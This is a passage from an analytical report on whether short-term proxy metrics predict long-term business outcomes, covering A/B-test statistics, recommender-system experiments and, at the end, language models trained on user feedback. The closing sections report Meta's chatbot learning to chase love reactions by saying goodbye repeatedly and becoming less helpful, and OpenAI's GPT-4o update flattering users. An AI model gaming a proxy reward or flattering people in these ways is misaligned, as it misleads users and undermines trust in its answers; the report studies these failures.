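- The new group renews at 90.05% and the old group at 89.95%, an apparent gain of 0.1 percentage points.

In another test of the same useless change, the old group might get more members with free evenings, and both metrics would appear to fall. If the service plots hundreds of these tests, the points will scatter around a line that rises by 0.1 / 0.08, or 1.25 percentage points per title. Comparing members with each other gives the same misleading figure. Statisticians call this problem correlated sampling error.

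Sigerson and colleagues describe a placebo test that shows how chance alone can make a proxy look related to another metric. An analyst takes real A/B tests and randomly reshuffles which users count as having had the new version. The shuffled groups differ only by chance, so every true effect is zero. Yet across the shuffled tests, the correlation between the estimated effects on two metrics equals, on average, the correlation between those metrics across users. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that the sampling errors of many of their proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with those of the long-term metric. A placebo test would therefore give each of these proxies a correlation of about 0.6 with that metric.

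In real tests, the true effects and the sampling errors both contribute. With n users in each group,

covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + 2 × user-level covariance / n

Sampling error inflates the variances in the same way. Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate the result with 1,500 simulated tests. The true effects on the proxy and the long-term metric have a correlation of 0.2. The sampling errors have a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The correlation between the estimated effects is therefore

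(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / (1 + 2) = 0.53

so a weak proxy looks like a fairly good one. The sign can be wrong too. If the true correlation were −0.2, as it might be for clickbait, the estimated effects would still have a correlation of +0.4.

Larger tests help, but adding more tests of the same size doesn't, because each one brings the same kind of error. With ten times as many users in each test, the apparent correlation in the simulated example falls from 0.53 to 0.28. Bibaut and colleagues found the same pattern in 96 comparisons at Netflix between a short-term and a long-term metric. When they cut each test to one million users, the slope was about 50% steeper than with 15 million.

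Correlated sampling error also weakens some of the encouraging evidence. Zhang and colleagues compared two-week and two-month results from the same members, so part of the agreement comes from shared errors. Zito and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the north star metric makes it hard to separate correlated errors from correlated effects. They also found that when the proxy had risen but the long-term effect was not significant, the estimated long-term effect still tended to be positive. They take this as support for launching based on the proxy, but correlated errors would produce the same pattern.

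### Removing the shared error

The most direct correction is to estimate the error term and subtract it. A company can measure the user-level covariance precisely because it has data on its whole user base. Bibaut and colleagues scale this covariance to the size of each test and subtract it from the covariance of the estimated effects. They correct the variances in the same way. In the simulated example, the corrected correlation is (1.6 − 1.4) / (3 − 2), or 0.2, which is the true value. At Netflix, the correction reduced the typical bias in the covariance between the two metrics by about 63%. The benchmark for this figure was the same correction applied to full-size tests, so it shows that the method works on small samples, but not that it recovers the true covariance.

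Unlike the uncorrected slope, the corrected slope gets closer to the right answer as tests accumulate, even if each test stays the same size. It can also be interpreted causally, as the part of a change's effect that passes through the proxy, but only if the change's side effects on the business metric are unrelated to its effect on the proxy. A trained model could easily violate that condition, since the versions that raise plays most by showing short episodes may also have the worst side effects.

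Tripuraneni and colleagues use a hierarchical model, which treats each measured effect as a true effect plus sampling error. The model assumes that the true effects follow a joint normal distribution and that the sampling errors have a known covariance. They fit it to all past tests to estimate how the true effects vary together. They then choose the weights for their combined proxy to maximise its correlation with the true long-term effect, given the size of the test.

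Another remedy requires no model. The analyst randomly splits the users in each test into two halves, then measures the effect on the proxy in one half and on the business metric in the other. Because the halves contain different people, their sampling errors are independent. However, each estimate is less precise because it uses half as many users.

Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2026 case study at Meta by Day, Dalton and colleagues, who used past experiments as instruments in a model that predicts long-term changes in new tests. An instrument is something that shifts the short-term metric for reasons unrelated to users' own habits. Random assignment to a new version does this, so the model can be fitted to differences that the company caused rather than to differences in users' free time. The model is also regularised, which means that it penalises large weights to avoid fitting noise.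 This matters when an archive has few long tests relative to the number of short-term metrics.

### Why a correction can pick the wrong proxy

All these corrections aim to estimate the link between proxy and metric accurately. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, points out that companies often need instead to rank many candidate proxies and pick the best. Using an archive from the fashion retailer Zalando, he argues that an accurate correction can make this ranking worse.

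The archive had 262 tests, with a median of 2.25 million customers per arm. Provenzano's north star metric was profit during the test and the following four weeks. Its reliability was 0.104, with a 95% interval that included zero, so about 90% of the variation in measured profit effects was sampling error. This was the lowest reliability of all 70 metrics, and the median candidate proxy had a reliability of 0.76. A perfect proxy, with no noise of its own and no shared error, would have a correlation of √0.104, or 0.32, with the measured profit effects.

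Provenzano explains his objection with two imaginary proxies. Proxy A is truly better, and its customer-level link to profit is also stronger:

| | Proxy A | Proxy B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of true effects | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Covariance of sampling errors | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Covariance of estimated effects | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Without a correction, A leads by 0.8. Subtracting the sampling covariance corrects the values of both proxies but shrinks the lead to 0.2. The subtraction does not reduce the uncertainty in the estimates, which comes from the limited number of tests and the noisy profit measure. The corrected method would therefore need 16 times as many tests to rank A first as often as the uncorrected method does.

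This argument requires that proxies with larger shared errors also tend to be better proxies. To check this, Provenzano ranked the proxies by splitting each test's customers into two halves. This ranking had a correlation of 0.65 with the ranking by shared error. At Zalando, then, the customer-level correlation was a fairly good guide to which proxies were better, although it exaggerated how good they were. The evidence is weaker than the 69 candidates suggest, because 55 of them are averages of the other 14. Among those 14, the correlation was 0.50, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.90.

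He then simulated archives with Zalando's characteristics and a known correct ranking of proxies. He measured how often each method ranked a random pair of proxies correctly, which guessing would do half the time. As a check, he repeated the simulation with uncorrelated sampling errors.

| Method | Right order, with errors as at Zalando | Right order, with uncorrelated errors |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.7% | 60.2% |
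| Correct only for noise in the proxy | 85.4% | 80.7% |
| Subtract the shared error and compare slopes | 73.0% | 71.5% |
| Subtract the shared error and divide by the spread of true proxy effects | 64.3% | 63.2% |

A mild correction beat no correction, but removing the shared error made the ranking worse. The uncorrected method did well only because the shared error carried useful information, and it lost most of its advantage when Provenzano removed that information. He also compared the methods on real tests that he had kept out of the ranking. The order of the methods closely matched the simulation's, but none differed from the uncorrected method by a statistically significant amount.

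With enough tests, subtracting the shared error and comparing slopes works better than the uncorrected method. In the simulations, 262 tests were enough when the north star's reliability was 0.60, but even 1,000 weren't enough at Zalando's reliability. Bibaut and colleagues validated their correction in simulations that assumed a reliability of at least 0.976, which no metric at Zalando reached.

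The Zalando result comes from a single retailer. On a platform with a lot of clickbait, the proxies with the strongest user-level correlations might be the worst, and removing the shared error would then improve the ranking. Even the top-ranked proxy may be bad, so a team that wants to know whether training on completed plays will raise renewals needs the sign and size of the effect-level correlation. It therefore still has to deal with the shared error, preferably by splitting its tests.

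### Testing the launch rule directly

A company can also calculate how much it would have gained by following a particular proxy, without estimating correlations. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to decision rules, such as "launch the version with the largest significant gain in the proxy", in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*. They identify the version the rule would have launched in each past test and add up those versions' effects on the north star metric.

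The obvious way to judge a proxy from past A/B tests is biased. A version can win on the proxy partly because its group happened to contain more engaged users, and those users also make its effect on the north star look better than it is. The calculation can therefore favour a bad proxy over a good one, and adding more tests only makes the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. Provenzano calculated the size of this bias for the Zalando proxies, assuming that no change had any effect. Launching whenever a proxy was significantly positive would still appear to raise profit by 0.83 standard errors for the median proxy. The bias was positive for all 69 candidates.

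Chou and colleagues remove this bias by dividing each test's users into several parts. They use the rule to pick a winner from all parts but one, measure the winner's effect on the north star in the remaining part, and repeat until each part has been held out once. The resulting estimate is slightly too low because the rule is applied to fewer users, but using more parts reduces this error.

Chou and colleagues used the method on 123 Netflix tests of changes intended to raise engagement. The existing rule was to launch the version with the largest significant gain in an established proxy. One alternative applied the same rule to a new proxy. A second, more permissive alternative was to launch the version with the largest gain in the new proxy if either proxy showed a significant gain. The permissive rule scored far higher than the other alternative under the biased calculation, but about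 the same under the corrected one. Chou and colleagues estimated that it would have increased the total gain in the north star by about 33% over the existing rule. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold, but Netflix adopted the permissive rule because the change was easy to make and the possible gain was large.

This estimate is of how much a better proxy can help people choose among finished versions. A model trained on the proxy would produce different versions, which the 123 tests did not cover.

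### Few long tests, and unusual ones

An archive can include only tests that ran long enough to measure the business metric, and most companies have few of them. To estimate a separate weight for each of ten short-term metrics, a company needs at least ten long tests, and usually many more for precise estimates. Even a large archive can contain less information than it seems to. At Zalando, a few tests had much larger effects than the rest and dominated the calculations. By Provenzano's measure, the 262 tests provided as much information about a typical proxy as roughly ten equally influential tests would.

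The long tests are also unusual. Sigerson and colleagues explain that teams tend to stop ordinary tests early if the effects are very large, especially if they are harmful. Because holdouts keep some users on the old version for months or years, companies usually reserve them for their most important changes. An archive may therefore have plenty of evidence about moderate improvements but very little about serious harm. Anyone who uses it to predict a harmful effect has to assume that the proxy works as well for losses as for gains.

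The workshop's participants generally agreed that a surrogate works well only for the type of change it was learned from. A surrogate learned from notification tests could be very misleading for a new ranking model, and it could become outdated even for notifications as the product changes.

The risk is greater when the proxy becomes a target, as in the workshop's example of sending notifications every seven days to raise day-7 engagement. A team that checked its archive first would find a strong correlation between day-7 and day-60 engagement, even after correcting for shared error, because none of the past tests used this trick.

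Training on a proxy from an archive can still work. While developing their combined proxy, Zito and colleagues found several metrics that correlated with the north star but were too narrow to include. Google added these signals directly to its machine-learning systems. Zito and colleagues report that this led to several launches that improved users' long-term experience, though they give no figures. They advise companies to re-estimate their proxies regularly, as their own team does every five to six months. They also recommend keeping a holdout group that receives none of the changes launched on the basis of the proxy. Comparing that group with everyone else measures the launches' combined effect on the north star, including any harm the proxy missed.

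## Randomised tests in deployed recommender and search systems

An archive of past experiments shows how a proxy performed across the changes a company's teams happened to test. There are fewer published accounts of single tests, but in some of them a company changed what a live ranking system optimised and then followed users for months or years.

The simplest such test turns off engagement ranking for some users. Most large platforms order their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, the estimated chance that a user will click, like, comment or keep watching. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected evidence from tests that gave some users a mostly chronological feed instead. In one Facebook test, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In tests in 2020, it fell by an average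 of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Several platforms with long-running tests also reported substantially lower retention.

Engagement signals can therefore be very valuable to a business. But the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the normal feeds also used quality scores and many other signals, and the chronological feeds usually kept some filters. It also compares engagement ranking with hardly any ranking, whereas a company that already ranks by engagement needs to know whether raising engagement further would help. The evidence on that is much more mixed.

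### Better models without better results

The travel site Booking.com had about 150 machine-learning models in use when it published *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019). Introducing a model usually helped the business, and these projects tended to bring higher returns than successful projects that used no machine learning. Improving a model that already worked helped less reliably.

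Bernardi and colleagues looked at 23 cases in which a new model challenged one that had already proved its value in a randomised test. For each pair, they compared the relative gain in offline score with the relative gain in a business metric, such as the share of visitors who book, in a new randomised test. The correlation between the two gains was −0.1, according to *Surprise*, a Data Science Central article about the paper. With only 23 pairs, a 90% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.3, so a modest positive link is possible but a strong one is unlikely. The result applies only to replacing good models, where the easy gains may already be gone.

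That is the first of the paper's four explanations: there may be little business value left to extract. Another is that a better model may change the experience of very few people. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, works through an example. The old model is right for 80% of users. The new one corrects half of the old one's mistakes but makes new errors for 5% of users, so its accuracy rises to 85%. The two models give different answers for only 15% of users, and the other 85% only add noise to the test. Booking.com therefore compares outcomes only among users for whom the models disagree. In this example, that cuts the traffic needed to detect a given effect by about 85%.

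The third explanation is that very accurate predictions can unsettle people. In a talk reported by the travel news site PhocusWire, Booking.com's Josh Wood said that accurately predicting which hotel room a business traveller would pick had still led to a bad result.

Only the fourth explanation concerns a weak proxy. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a user was looking at. Users clicked, presumably to compare them, but the number of near-identical options overwhelmed them and fewer booked. This is one of the clearest published examples of a trained model raising its proxy and hurting sales, but the paper gives no figures for it. The paper also doesn't show how many of the 23 disappointing or successful comparisons each explanation accounts for. Netflix blamed its flat A/B tests mainly on misaligned proxies. If Booking.com had assumed the same, it might have worked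 on the wrong problem.

A more accurate model can also lose sales by being slow. When Booking.com deliberately made its pages about 30% slower, its conversion rate fell by about 0.5%. The company can separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the predictions by adding a control group for which it doesn't run the model.

Some changes have effects too small for even a large company to detect. In 2018 Facebook reworked its feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal survey of 100,000 people that compared the new feed with a six-month holdout and found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were equal in size, the earlier sample-size formula implies that the survey would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.02 standard deviations. Typical ranking experiments move such broad measures by less than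 0.05 standard deviations, so the survey could have missed a small benefit or harm.

### Worse search results, more revenue

In one experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing, a bug gave users very poor results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives used share of all searches and revenue per search as long-term goals, so the bug looked like a large improvement by the obvious short-term measures.

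People who couldn't find what they wanted had to search again. The advertisements also looked more useful next to poor results, so people clicked on them more. Kohavi and colleagues break down the number of queries to show the problem:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so it can't measure how a change affects that number. Bad search results raise queries per session because each task takes more searches. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of the measure it used to judge experiments, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. Queries per session should fall if people find answers faster, but it can also fall because they give up.

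Kohavi and colleagues do not give the length of the test. They infer the long-term damage instead of measuring it, and nobody would leave such a bug running long enough to measure it. They compare the bug to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until customers go elsewhere. If each session kept earning 30% more, the number of sessions would have to fall by 23% before Bing lost revenue.

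Bing later deliberately degraded its results in a 2013 experiment that Sigerson and colleagues cite. Users again worked harder to refine their queries, but they "gradually lost confidence so they came back less frequently". This supports the mechanism, but not any particular estimate of the eventual loss.

A proxy can even rise when users haven't changed their behaviour. In another Microsoft experiment, extra code ran whenever someone clicked on a search result. It made the site slightly slower, yet recorded clicks went up. The delay gave browsers more time to report each click before loading the next page, so fewer clicks went missing from the data.

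### Effects that changed sign over time

The best-known reversals come from tests that ran much longer than usual. In all four cases below, the early result pointed the wrong way.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality terms from its ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Activity lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered after three months and rose above the holdout's |
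| Facebook sent fewer notifications | Less use | More use after a year |
| Google showed fewer search advertisements | Less revenue | More revenue in the long run |

The top row is the Facebook test mentioned earlier, whose users the company called the minimal integrity holdout. The largest impact came from turning off the protections against clickbait and against "ad farms", which are pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. A likely explanation is that people clicked on more of these posts, were disappointed, and gradually came to expect less from their feed.

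Cunningham and colleagues take the one-month figure from an internal Facebook document and the two-year result from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. They give no figure for the later decline, so we can't tell how much the two-year loss outweighed the early gain. The test also changed several ranking terms at once.

Many participants in their workshop had seen engagement and quality pull in opposite directions, especially for political and health content. A platform can't measure this conflict just from the posts its users saw, because a ranking that rewards both engagement and quality leaves out posts that are low in both. The posts in the feed may then show a negative correlation between the two even if there is none among all posts.

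By contrast, YouTube's test lowered the ranking of videos the company classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, and the company accepted a loss of watch time. If it had decided after three weeks, it would probably have dropped the change. The figures come from a YouTube executive's account in a business book, which is good evidence that the company believed the result, but outsiders can check little of it.

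A simple model shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose a change has an immediate effect, and a second effect that grows as users learn what to expect:

effect after t days = immediate effect + learned effect × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

Here h is the half-life, the time it takes for half of the learned effect to appear. Google found that this kind of exponential curve fitted its advertising experiments well. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop put the half-life of a ranking change's effect on daily users at around a month. Suppose ranking tabloid-style videos lower immediately costs 1% of watch time, because users no longer see videos they would have clicked on, but eventually adds 1.3% as they come to trust the recommendations. With a half-life of 30 days, only 28% of the learned effect has appeared after two weeks. The net effect is −0.5% after three weeks, zero after about nine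 weeks and +0.14% after three months. These inputs are invented to match YouTube's first figure, but they show that a reversal doesn't require a sudden change in behaviour.

#### Fewer notifications

Facebook tested sending fewer notifications. Visits fell at first, because a notification brings some people back to the app at once. In a post quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), the company's data scientists say they suspected that users who were more satisfied would eventually use Facebook more, so they kept the test going for a year. Use slowly recovered and ended higher than in the comparison group. They attribute the gain to less disruption, which led people to open the app more often of their own accord.

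A company can also avoid much of the trade-off by choosing a better target. Instagram used to select notifications with a model that predicted clicks. Meta (2022) describes a new model that estimates how much each notification changes a user's activity. The new model sent substantially fewer notifications, with no decline in engagement.

The two models would choose differently between two hypothetical users. The first opens the app on 95% of days with a notification and 94% of days without, and clicks on 40% of notifications. The second opens it on 30% of days with a notification and 20% of days without, and clicks on 15%. A model that predicts clicks favours the first user, who clicks more often but would nearly always have opened the app anyway. The replacement model estimates the treatment effect of a notification on visits, so it favours the second user, for whom a notification adds ten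 times as many visits.

#### Fewer advertisements

In experiments at Google, described in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured ads blindness and sightedness, which are changes in how inclined people are to interact with the advertisements on a search page. Their paper *Focus on the Long-Term* found that these changes depend on the quality of the advertisements people have already seen or clicked on. Quality includes both the relevance of the advertisement and the page it leads to.

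A blog post about the research, also called *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), explains how more advertising can reduce revenue. Google has to fill the extra places with less relevant advertisements. Revenue rises at first because users have more advertisements to click on. Over time, they look at and click on advertisements less, and use the site less. Suppose extra advertisements raise revenue by 4% immediately, but users later become 6% less likely to click on any advertisement. Revenue is then 1.04 × 0.94, or about 98%, of what it was before.

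Hohnhold and colleagues used their long experiments to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term metrics. The results led Google to give advertisement quality more weight in its auctions and to halve the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages. Companies don't usually cut advertising that much because of a weak result, so the decision is some evidence that the result was strong. However, in some of the mobile experiments the learned effects were still growing after many weeks of treatment, so their final size is hard to estimate.

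### Training on the time until a user returns

If a proxy is weak, a company can replace it with one closer to the goal. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Cunningham and colleagues report that clicks fell in the short term but retention rose in the long term. Watch time is still a proxy, but a misleading title is much less likely to keep someone watching for ten minutes than to get them to click.

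Kuaishou went further by training its ranker directly on the time until a user's next visit. Existing models predicted eight kinds of response to each video, including watch time, likes, follows and comments. For each request, the ranker chose eight weights between 0 and 4, multiplied each prediction by its weight and added up the results. The app then showed the six videos with the highest totals. Retention training therefore adjusted how much each existing proxy counted for each request by a user.

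The reward compared each return time with a predicted one. To make the prediction, Cai and colleagues first found the time within which 60% of returns happened. A separate model then predicted the probability p that a given user would return sooner than that. The reward was

actual return time / ((1 − p) × 60th percentile of return times)

with a cap of 3, and training tried to make it as small as possible. For example, suppose the 60th percentile is 20 hours. A user with p = 0.9 has a predicted return time of 2 hours, and one with p = 0.2 has a predicted return time of 16 hours. If both return after 8 hours, the first has a ratio of 4, which the cap reduces to 3, and the second has a ratio of 0.5. The same absence counts as a poor result for the first user and a good one for the second.

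The denominator is only a lower bound on the expected return time. It follows from Markov's inequality, by which the average of a non-negative quantity is at least any threshold times the probability of reaching that threshold. For a very regular user, p is close to 1 and the denominator is close to zero, so almost any absence may hit the cap. The reward then gives little information about which recommendations brought that user back sooner.

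Kuaishou randomly divided users between this ranker and the cross-entropy method, which searches for good ranking weights by trial and error. After more than 100 days, the new ranker had increased daily active users by 0.2% and seventh-day retention by 0.063%, in addition to the gains already mentioned in next-day retention (0.053%) and app openings.

Cai and colleagues regard differences of 0.1% in daily users and 0.01% in retention as statistically significant on platforms of this size. The gains in users and retention grew slowly until day 80 and then rose sharply until day 100, so a test of ordinary length would have missed most of the benefit. The paper doesn't explain the sharp rise.

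The live test can't show how much of the improvement came from the reward, because the new system also used a different learning algorithm, separate rankers for very active and less active users, and a method for keeping training stable. A simulation built from public Kuaishou data separates some of these parts. Simulated next-day retention was 58.7% with the cross-entropy method and 59.2% with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A basic version of the new ranker, which learned from return times over many sessions but had none of the other additions, reached 60.1%. When trained to optimise only the next return, it reached 59.6%. The full system reached 61.8%, so in the simulator the additions (including the normalised reward) contributed slightly more than the switch from the cross-entropy method to the basic ranker. However, the simulated users were a model fitted to past behaviour,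 and the improvement in the simulator was far larger than in the app.

### Rewards for deeper sessions at Pinterest

Pinterest chose a compromise between clicks and return visits. On Pinterest, users browse images called pins, open the ones that interest them and save some for later. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for actions within a session that predict whether someone will become a regular user.

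They studied people who had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. They then checked whether each person's behaviour on a chosen day preceded a lasting change, defined as at least three active days in each of the following two weeks. About 4% of these occasional users met that standard. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of examples was moderately good at predicting who would. Given one person who became a regular user and one who did not, it gave the first a higher score 65–70% of the time.

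The signals looked very different once Wang and colleagues adjusted for how much each person had seen. Suppose someone normally sees 50 pins a day and clicks on four, a rate of 8%. One day they see 200 and click on ten, a rate of 5%. The number of clicks was unusually high that day, even though the person found a smaller share of the pins worth clicking on.

Clicks on pins were positively associated with becoming a regular user when the team compared each day's activity with the user's own past activity, but negatively associated when it compared the rate per pin seen with the user's usual rate. The association also turned negative for light engagement with many topics, the variety of pins from which people started exploring, and the number of different parts of the app they used. It stayed positive under both methods for saves, moving from one related pin to the next, and deeper engagement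 with varied topics.

A reward based on the number of clicks could therefore have encouraged broad, shallow browsing. But the team's correction doesn't make the remaining signals causal. Someone redecorating a kitchen may save more pins today and come back more often next week because of that project, whatever Pinterest recommends. Users also returned about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is also observational. They used the analysis to choose candidates for A/B tests.

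Pinterest designed three kinds of reward. The first adds up valuable actions later in the session, such as saves and downloads, and gives more credit to those that come soon after the recommendation. The second penalises pins that a user opens and abandons almost immediately, with no valuable action afterwards. The third gives extra weight in training to engagement with pins outside the user's established interests. Pinterest added each reward to a ranker that still predicted immediate reactions, and tuned the weights to keep immediate engagement about the same.

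The tests on the home feed used 1.5% of traffic and usually ran for three to four weeks. "Core" users are the more active ones.

| Reward | Successful sessions, core users | Successful sessions, other users | Total time, core users | Total time, other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for abandoned pins | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
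| New interests | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

These figures are encouraging, but a "successful session" is any session with at least one action from a list that includes saving, searching, opening a pin and downloading. This measure is much closer to the rewards than to Pinterest's long-term goal. The number of weekly active users is a better test, and it rose by about 0.1% with the deeper-session reward. Adding that reward to the notifications ranker produced a similar gain of 0.11%. Wang and colleagues describe all their reported effects as statistically significant, but they give no intervals and don't report revenue.

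The penalty for abandoned pins nearly failed. Its first version treated every opening shorter than one second as abandoned, and overall results on the home feed improved. Further measurement showed that retention and engagement were declining among less active users. The ranker was also sending more people from the home feed to related pins while reducing engagement elsewhere in the app. For less active users, an opening of just over half a second often led to something useful, so the ranker had been penalising recommendations that worked.

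The team lowered the threshold to half a second for those users and retuned the weight of the penalty. In a month-long test of the new version, time in the app rose by 0.35%, and the trends in daily and weekly users were positive for both groups. Like the earlier example of selective viewers, this episode shows the danger of relying on averages. It also shows why the shorter tests need some caution, since with a half-life of 30 days, a four-week test would capture a little under half of any learned effect.

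### Which cases become public

Striking reversals are easier to publish than tests whose early and late results agree, and industry experts consider reversals rare. For example, Kohavi and colleagues' paper is famous partly for the Bing bug, but it also reports an unsuccessful search for experiments whose significant results later changed sign.

Selection also hides some reversals. YouTube, Facebook and Google discovered their delayed gains only because they tolerated a loss for months. Most companies would stop a test after three weeks if it reduced watch time or revenue, so they would never learn that the change would have led to a gain later. We therefore can't estimate how common such effects are from the four reversals in the table.

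The success stories are subject to publication bias. Employees of Kuaishou and Pinterest wrote about systems that their own companies had built and launched. A team whose retention reward did nothing has much less reason to write a paper, and Pinterest might never have published its account of its first penalty if the second version had also failed. Kohavi and colleagues give some idea of how often tested ideas fail. Only about a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the metrics they were meant to improve, and about 10% of the roughly 12,000 experiments that Google ran in 2009 led to business changes.

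Hardly any of the public cases isolate the effect of training on one reward instead of another. Bing's revenue rose because of a bug. Google changed the number of advertisements, and Facebook changed the number of notifications and removed terms from a ranking formula. These cases show how users respond when a company raises a proxy or lets it fall, but no model produced those changes by optimising a reward. Booking.com's hotel recommender did optimise a reward, but its example includes no numbers. Kuaishou changed its learning method and its reward together, so its results don't isolate the effect of the reward.

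Pinterest's tests on search, related pins and notifications come closest to isolating the effect of the added reward. The control rankers predicted only immediate engagement, while the test rankers also predicted the deeper-session reward. Successful sessions rose by 0.15% for related pins and 0.14% for notifications, and the share of searches that led to a meaningful action rose by 0.25%. However, the added reward also had its own weight in the ranking formula, so the groups differed in more than their training data. A stricter test would give both groups the same model and the same amount of tuning, randomly shuffle the new reward in the control group's training data, and run until the difference in retention stopped growing.

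## Language models trained on signals from their users

Unlike a recommender, which chooses among existing titles, a language model writes its own output, so training on a proxy reward can change its tone, its honesty and how much work it attempts. Feedback is also scarce because most users read an answer and move on. Developers therefore often train a reward model to predict users' reactions, then train the language model on those predictions.

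### Training a chatbot to earn love reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used these reactions as a reward, although only about 0.1% of replies receive one.

The team chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention, defined as using the chatbot between days 8 and 14 after the first day. After adjusting for first-day activity, such as the number of prompts, users who gave hearts to a share of replies ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of retention. The same difference in the share of replies given a thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share given a thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

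This is a user-level correlation, so it may only mean that enthusiastic people both give hearts and come back. Even if hearts did cause retention at this rate, the gain would be tiny. Raising love reactions by 28% takes them from 0.1% to 0.128% of replies, about 1/360 of a ten-point rise, so the odds of retention would go up by 0.02%. If half of all users are retained, retention would rise by 0.005 percentage points, and by the earlier sample-size formula a test would need about 1.4 billion users per group to detect it. Training on love reactions can noticeably affect retention only if whatever earns the extra hearts also improves the chatbot for the many people who never give one, and the regression doesn't show whether it does.

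The reward model learned from a million conversations, a tenth of which ended in a love reaction. It scored a loved reply above an ordinary one 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to increase love reactions. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the measured changes in love reactions. This is strong evidence that the reward model predicts changes in love reactions, but it doesn't show whether those changes predict changes in retention.

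Meta then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They used the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3) and differed only in the weight on predicted love reactions. Meta randomly assigned each user in a live test to one of the three versions.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
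| Love reactions in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each group sent about a million prompts, so the love rates equal roughly 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 hearts. Han and colleagues calculate a 95% interval of 19% to 37% for the aggressive version's gain and 0.7% to 19% for the moderate version's. They treat every prompt as independent, although one user can give many hearts. If this clustering raised the variance by a fifth, the moderate version's gain would no longer be statistically significant. The aggressive version's gain would remain significant after a much larger increase in variance.

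The aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, but that percentage is hard to interpret because such scores have no natural zero. The helpfulness model learned from annotators' choices between pairs of answers. On its scale, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would choose the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, which is a real loss but smaller than a 16% drop suggests.

Users often give a heart as they leave, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. If "bye" doubles a reply's chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes account for only about two points of the 28% rise. Most of the rise probably came from a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both love-trained versions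 also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The live test has no published result for retention, so it shows that Meta can train a chatbot to earn more hearts, but not that doing so improves retention. A fall in retention is plausible, since a chatbot that ends conversations and asks fewer questions gives people less reason to come back, and the reward would not reflect the loss. Han and colleagues call love reactions "a solid proxy for user satisfaction", but their evidence for that is the comparison between users. They list retention among the signals to explore in future work, and warn that such long-term signals are much harder to model.

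### An update that users preferred and OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday it had decided that the model was behaving badly and changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

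OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memories of past conversations, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

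Training changes that are harmless alone can together favour flattery, as an invented example shows. Suppose an honest answer beats a flattering one by 0.20 points on the main reward. A reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favours the flattering answer by 0.12 points, and a second change to training favours it by another 0.12. The honest answer still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.04 points and training reinforces it.

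OpenAI blamed the thumbs reward only in part. It wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It said the thumbs signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had attributed the problem simply to too much focus on short-term feedback, and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs reward, which would be needed to isolate that reward's effect.

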